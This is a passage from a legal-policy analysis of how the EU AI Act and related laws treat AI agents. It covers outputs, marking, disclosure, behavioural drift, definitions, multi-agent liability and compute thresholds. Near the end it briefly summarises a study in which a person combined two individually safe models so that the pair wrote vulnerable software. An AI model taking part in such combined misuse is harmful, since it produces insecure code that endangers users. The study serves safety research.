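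Hacker and Holweg agree that actions are outputs. They argue that the list in Article 3(1) only gives examples, and that an action in any case depends on text or numbers the model produced first. They cite Moreau and Henning (2026) for the opposite view. The agent remains an AI system even if one counts only the command as the model's output and treats the refund as the work of ordinary software, because the command still influences a virtual environment.

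Whether an agent's actions count as outputs matters more for marking, because Article 50(2), the rule on synthetic content, requires providers to mark "the outputs of the AI system". In *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, Chan (2025) argued that this probably includes actions. Chan reasoned that a purchase is a decision that influences an environment, that the definition's list of outputs is open-ended, and that a request to a website is usually text anyway. Chan also appealed to the article's purpose, since people may mistake thousands of agents' "likes" on a political post for human opinion.

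Chan proposed that providers add a line to each web request identifying it as AI-generated, with a digital signature so the recipient could check who added it. Chan acknowledged that anyone who controls the request could delete the line, and that a platform that receives it might not show it to users.

The Commission took the opposite view in its July 2026 guidelines. Under them, an action that people are not meant to perceive directly, such as a web request or a browser click, is not synthetic content and needs no mark. Code, including database commands, is also exempt. If the shop's agent deletes a record and then writes to the customer about it, the marking rule covers the message but not the deletion.

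The Commission's answer is sensible for deletions, since a mark would neither prevent one nor help the customer. It is less convincing for Chan's example, because people see the number of likes go up without seeing an agent click, and misleading people about public opinion is one of the harms that Article 50 is meant to reduce. Still, the answer is consistent with Article 3(1), because an action can be an output that makes software an AI system without being content that needs a mark.

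### Whether the existing definitions are enough

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are "sufficient to cover AI agents", and that agents are not a separate category. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and it counts as a system because it usually has an interface. The Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when it considers designating the model as a systemic risk. It also calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and has invited bids for work on testing their safety and security.

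The Commission seems to be right that the EU AI Act's definition covers AI agents. Nannini and colleagues find that an agent satisfies every element of Article 3(1), and think that legislators deliberately chose a definition that would not need updating for each new design. But they conclude that "high-risk agentic systems with untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

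*Drift* means that the agent's behaviour changes during use, for example because it accumulates memories or adjusts its plans after seeing results. The provider of a high-risk system must assess it before putting it on the market. Article 3(23) treats a later change as a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee it in that assessment and it affects compliance. Suppose a recruitment agent remembers which candidates managers liked and gradually favours people who resemble them. If the provider cannot trace the change, it cannot tell whether the agent ranking applicants is still the one it assessed.

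Nannini and colleagues reached this conclusion through legal analysis, working partly from unfinished technical standards. It is also narrower than it sounds, since a provider could keep better logs or stop the agent from carrying memories between cases. But it does point to a real weakness in the Commission's answer, because a definition can cover a product even when the duties attached to it are written for products that stay the same after sale.

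Another disagreement is over whether agents sold for any purpose are high-risk. Hacker and Holweg argue that a general purpose does not make an agent high-risk. Article 25 describes how a general-purpose system becomes high-risk when someone changes its purpose, which would be pointless if every such system were high-risk already. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 are stricter, according to Mayer Brown. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes them. Under the draft, a company that sells a do-anything agent must either exclude high-risk uses such as hiring or comply with the high-risk rules.

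Hacker and Holweg want regulators to pay more attention to *orchestration*, the work of coordinating several agents. Orchestration software divides a job into parts, assigns each part to an agent, passes information between them, checks the results and decides when to ask a person. A mistake at this level can spread to every agent below it. Hacker and Holweg also consider a new legal category for general-purpose AI (GPAI) agents that many other companies build on. The company that assembled such a "GPAI agent" would have duties like those of a model developer.

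There are good arguments for the category. Dealing with a fault once, at its source, takes less work than dealing with it in every product built on the agent. The model inside may also have been trained with less than 10^23 or 10^25 FLOP, so some or all of the duties for models would not apply. And the high-risk lists omit some risky uses, such as Hacker and Holweg's example of an agent that writes and installs security updates on laptops around the world.

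They nevertheless see "no major urgency" for reform. They argue that most of the risk comes from the model, and that agents typically channel its abilities without creating fundamentally new ones. This argument is hard to reconcile with a frozen model that went from fixing 20% of software faults to fixing 50%. It also offers little reassurance about a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, whose developer normally has no duty to assess systemic risk. Their argument that other laws cover some of the risk is stronger. For example, the main duties of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act apply to many software products from December 11, 2027, whether or not the products contain AI.

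### What agents must disclose

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(1) has required providers to ensure that people who interact directly with an AI system know that it is one. This is straightforward for a chatbot, but an agent may contact people its user never mentioned. In April, Hacker and Holweg thought that an agent could email a restaurant without identifying itself as AI, because the reader would not be interacting with the system directly.

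The Commission's July guidelines are broader. Their examples of interaction include making bookings, managing correspondence, negotiating contracts and buying things. If a provider cannot predict whether its agent will deal with people, it must design the agent to identify itself wherever dealing with people is reasonably likely. The agent must also identify itself to its user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back.

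Under the guidelines, an agent must disclose that it is artificial and identify the person it acts for. This goes further than Article 50(1), which requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system, and Mayer Brown comments that the duty may be more extensive than companies anticipated. A court could reject this part because the guidelines are not binding. The addition is still useful, because a customer who is offered a refund has more reason to care which company is responsible for it than whether a person typed the offer.

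In July, the European Commission approved only the content of the guidelines. *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) says that they would apply after formal adoption, once translations were ready. The translations are now on the Commission's page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on November 5.

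The notice duty in Article 50(1) depends on an interaction, so it does not cover some of what an agent does to people. If the shop's agent deletes a customer's record during a nightly clean-up, the customer has not interacted with the agent and receives no notice. The duty also does not cover messages sent only between machines.

### Would a legal definition of "AI agent" last?

The law firm Steptoe notes that EU law has no harmonised definition of an AI agent. US states had hardly begun to write their own definitions when their 2026 legislative sessions opened. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked 210 bills in 42 states during 2025 and found few that directly addressed agents. The early experiments were a Delaware "sandbox" for supervised trials and a Virginia pilot that uses agents to help reduce regulation.

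The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that 49 states have adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means "used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records" without review by an individual. As written, this definition covers both the shop's refund agent and an out-of-office reply.

Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents by features they usually share, such as planning and acting over several steps to reach a user's goal. Nannini and colleagues use a longer list of features.

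| Source | What makes something an agent | Refund agent | Out-of-office reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, 1999 | It acts or responds without individual review | Yes | Yes |
| European Commission's page on agents | It processes input from its environment and acts on it | Yes | Yes, unless the thing must also be an AI system |
| Singapore's framework | It plans and acts over several steps towards a user's goal | Yes | No |
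| Nannini and colleagues | It plans, calls outside tools, carries out intermediate steps, changes things outside itself and adapts to results | Yes | No |

The 1999 definition has lasted partly because it is so broad. Its breadth does little harm because the act lets people make contracts through software, and covering a simple program burdens no one. The same definition would be absurd in a law that required yearly audits, because even simple programs would need them.

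The narrower definitions fit today's agents better but depend more on how engineers build those agents. If a future model can do in one pass what now takes a plan and a loop, a definition that requires several steps will not cover it. A company might also divide an agent into components that each take a single step and argue that none of them is an agent.

Hacker and Holweg cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in early 2025. If that is even roughly right, "agent" will soon describe a large share of ordinary office software, and a law about agents will have the same scope problem as a law about AI.

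Some proposals rely on autonomy instead. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren describes a "Risk Jump" proposed by Yousefi and colleagues in 2025, under which a highly autonomous system would become high-risk regardless of its use. Nugteren would also consider whether the agent can act long after its last instruction and how sensitive its tools are, distinguishing an agent that can only query a search engine from one with access to financial systems.

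The sensitivity of the tools is the more promising criterion. An inspector can check an agent's permissions in the settings of the systems it connects to, and those permissions mean the same thing after the company replaces the model. A rule could apply to any AI system that can move money or destroy records without a person's approval. It would cover the shop's agent because of its dangerous permission, and the shop could take the agent out of scope by removing that permission, which the legislature should want. The hard part would be listing the permissions that matter, and that list would need updating too.

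### Teams of agents from several companies

It is unclear whether agents from different companies form a single AI system when they work together. Suppose a customer's shopping agent requests a refund from a shop's agent, which consults a third company's agent about fraud, and the money goes to the wrong person. Each agent is an AI system with its own provider, but if the three together are also a system, nobody is obviously its provider.

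Nugteren reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, linked components that together influence a high-risk decision count as one AI system, and that this extends to agents. A company therefore could not escape the rules by splitting a hiring tool into three harmless-looking agents. But the draft relies on a shared high-risk purpose, which agents under separate control may not have.

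Compute thresholds have a similar gap. Suppose each of the three agents runs on a different model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If a developer merged the models' weights, the EU would add up their training compute, get 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP and presume systemic risk. If the models only exchange messages, each is counted separately and stays below the threshold, however closely they work together.

Testing models separately can also miss what they do in combination. Nugteren cites *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), in which Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt combined Claude 3 Opus with Llama 2 70B. The pair produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with less than 3% for either model alone. Nugteren attributes the failure solely to the interaction between the models, but the experiment concerned a person who deliberately combines them, so it is better evidence about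 misuse than about accidents between agents.

The 2010 "Flash Crash" is a closer precedent for accidents. Automated trading systems reacted to a single sell order and to one another, briefly erasing nearly $1 trillion in market value, although none of them had malfunctioned.

After an accident, each company can report only what it saw. The official record is divided too, because providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to national authorities, while providers of models with systemic risk report to the AI Office. Shaokun Zhang and colleagues (2025), whom Nugteren also cites, tested how well AI could trace failures in teams of agents. At best, it named the agent responsible in 53.5% of cases and found the step where things went wrong in 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the logs and were uncertain about 15% to 30% of cases. The experts had the complete logs,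 whereas the shop and its two counterparts would each have only their own.

Nugteren recommends that agents carry verifiable identifiers and keep structured records of their interactions. These would show which agents were involved in a mistake, but not which company should have prevented it.

Contract law offers the simpler approach of holding each company to what its agent does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for misleading information its chatbot gave a passenger about bereavement fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate agent. Hacker and Holweg propose that EU law attribute an agent's commitments to the company that deploys it, unless the other side knew or should have known that the agent was exceeding its authority. Under their proposal, agents would state their authority in machine-readable form, and some transactions,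 such as selling a company's core assets, would be prohibited for agents or need extra safeguards.

Under that scheme, the shop's agent could announce that it may refund up to $200, and the shopping agent could check the limit before accepting. A court could then decide whether the shop was bound by the refund without deciding whether the three agents were one AI system. The scheme would help much less in a case like the Flash Crash, where the people who lost money might have had no contract with the company whose software started it.
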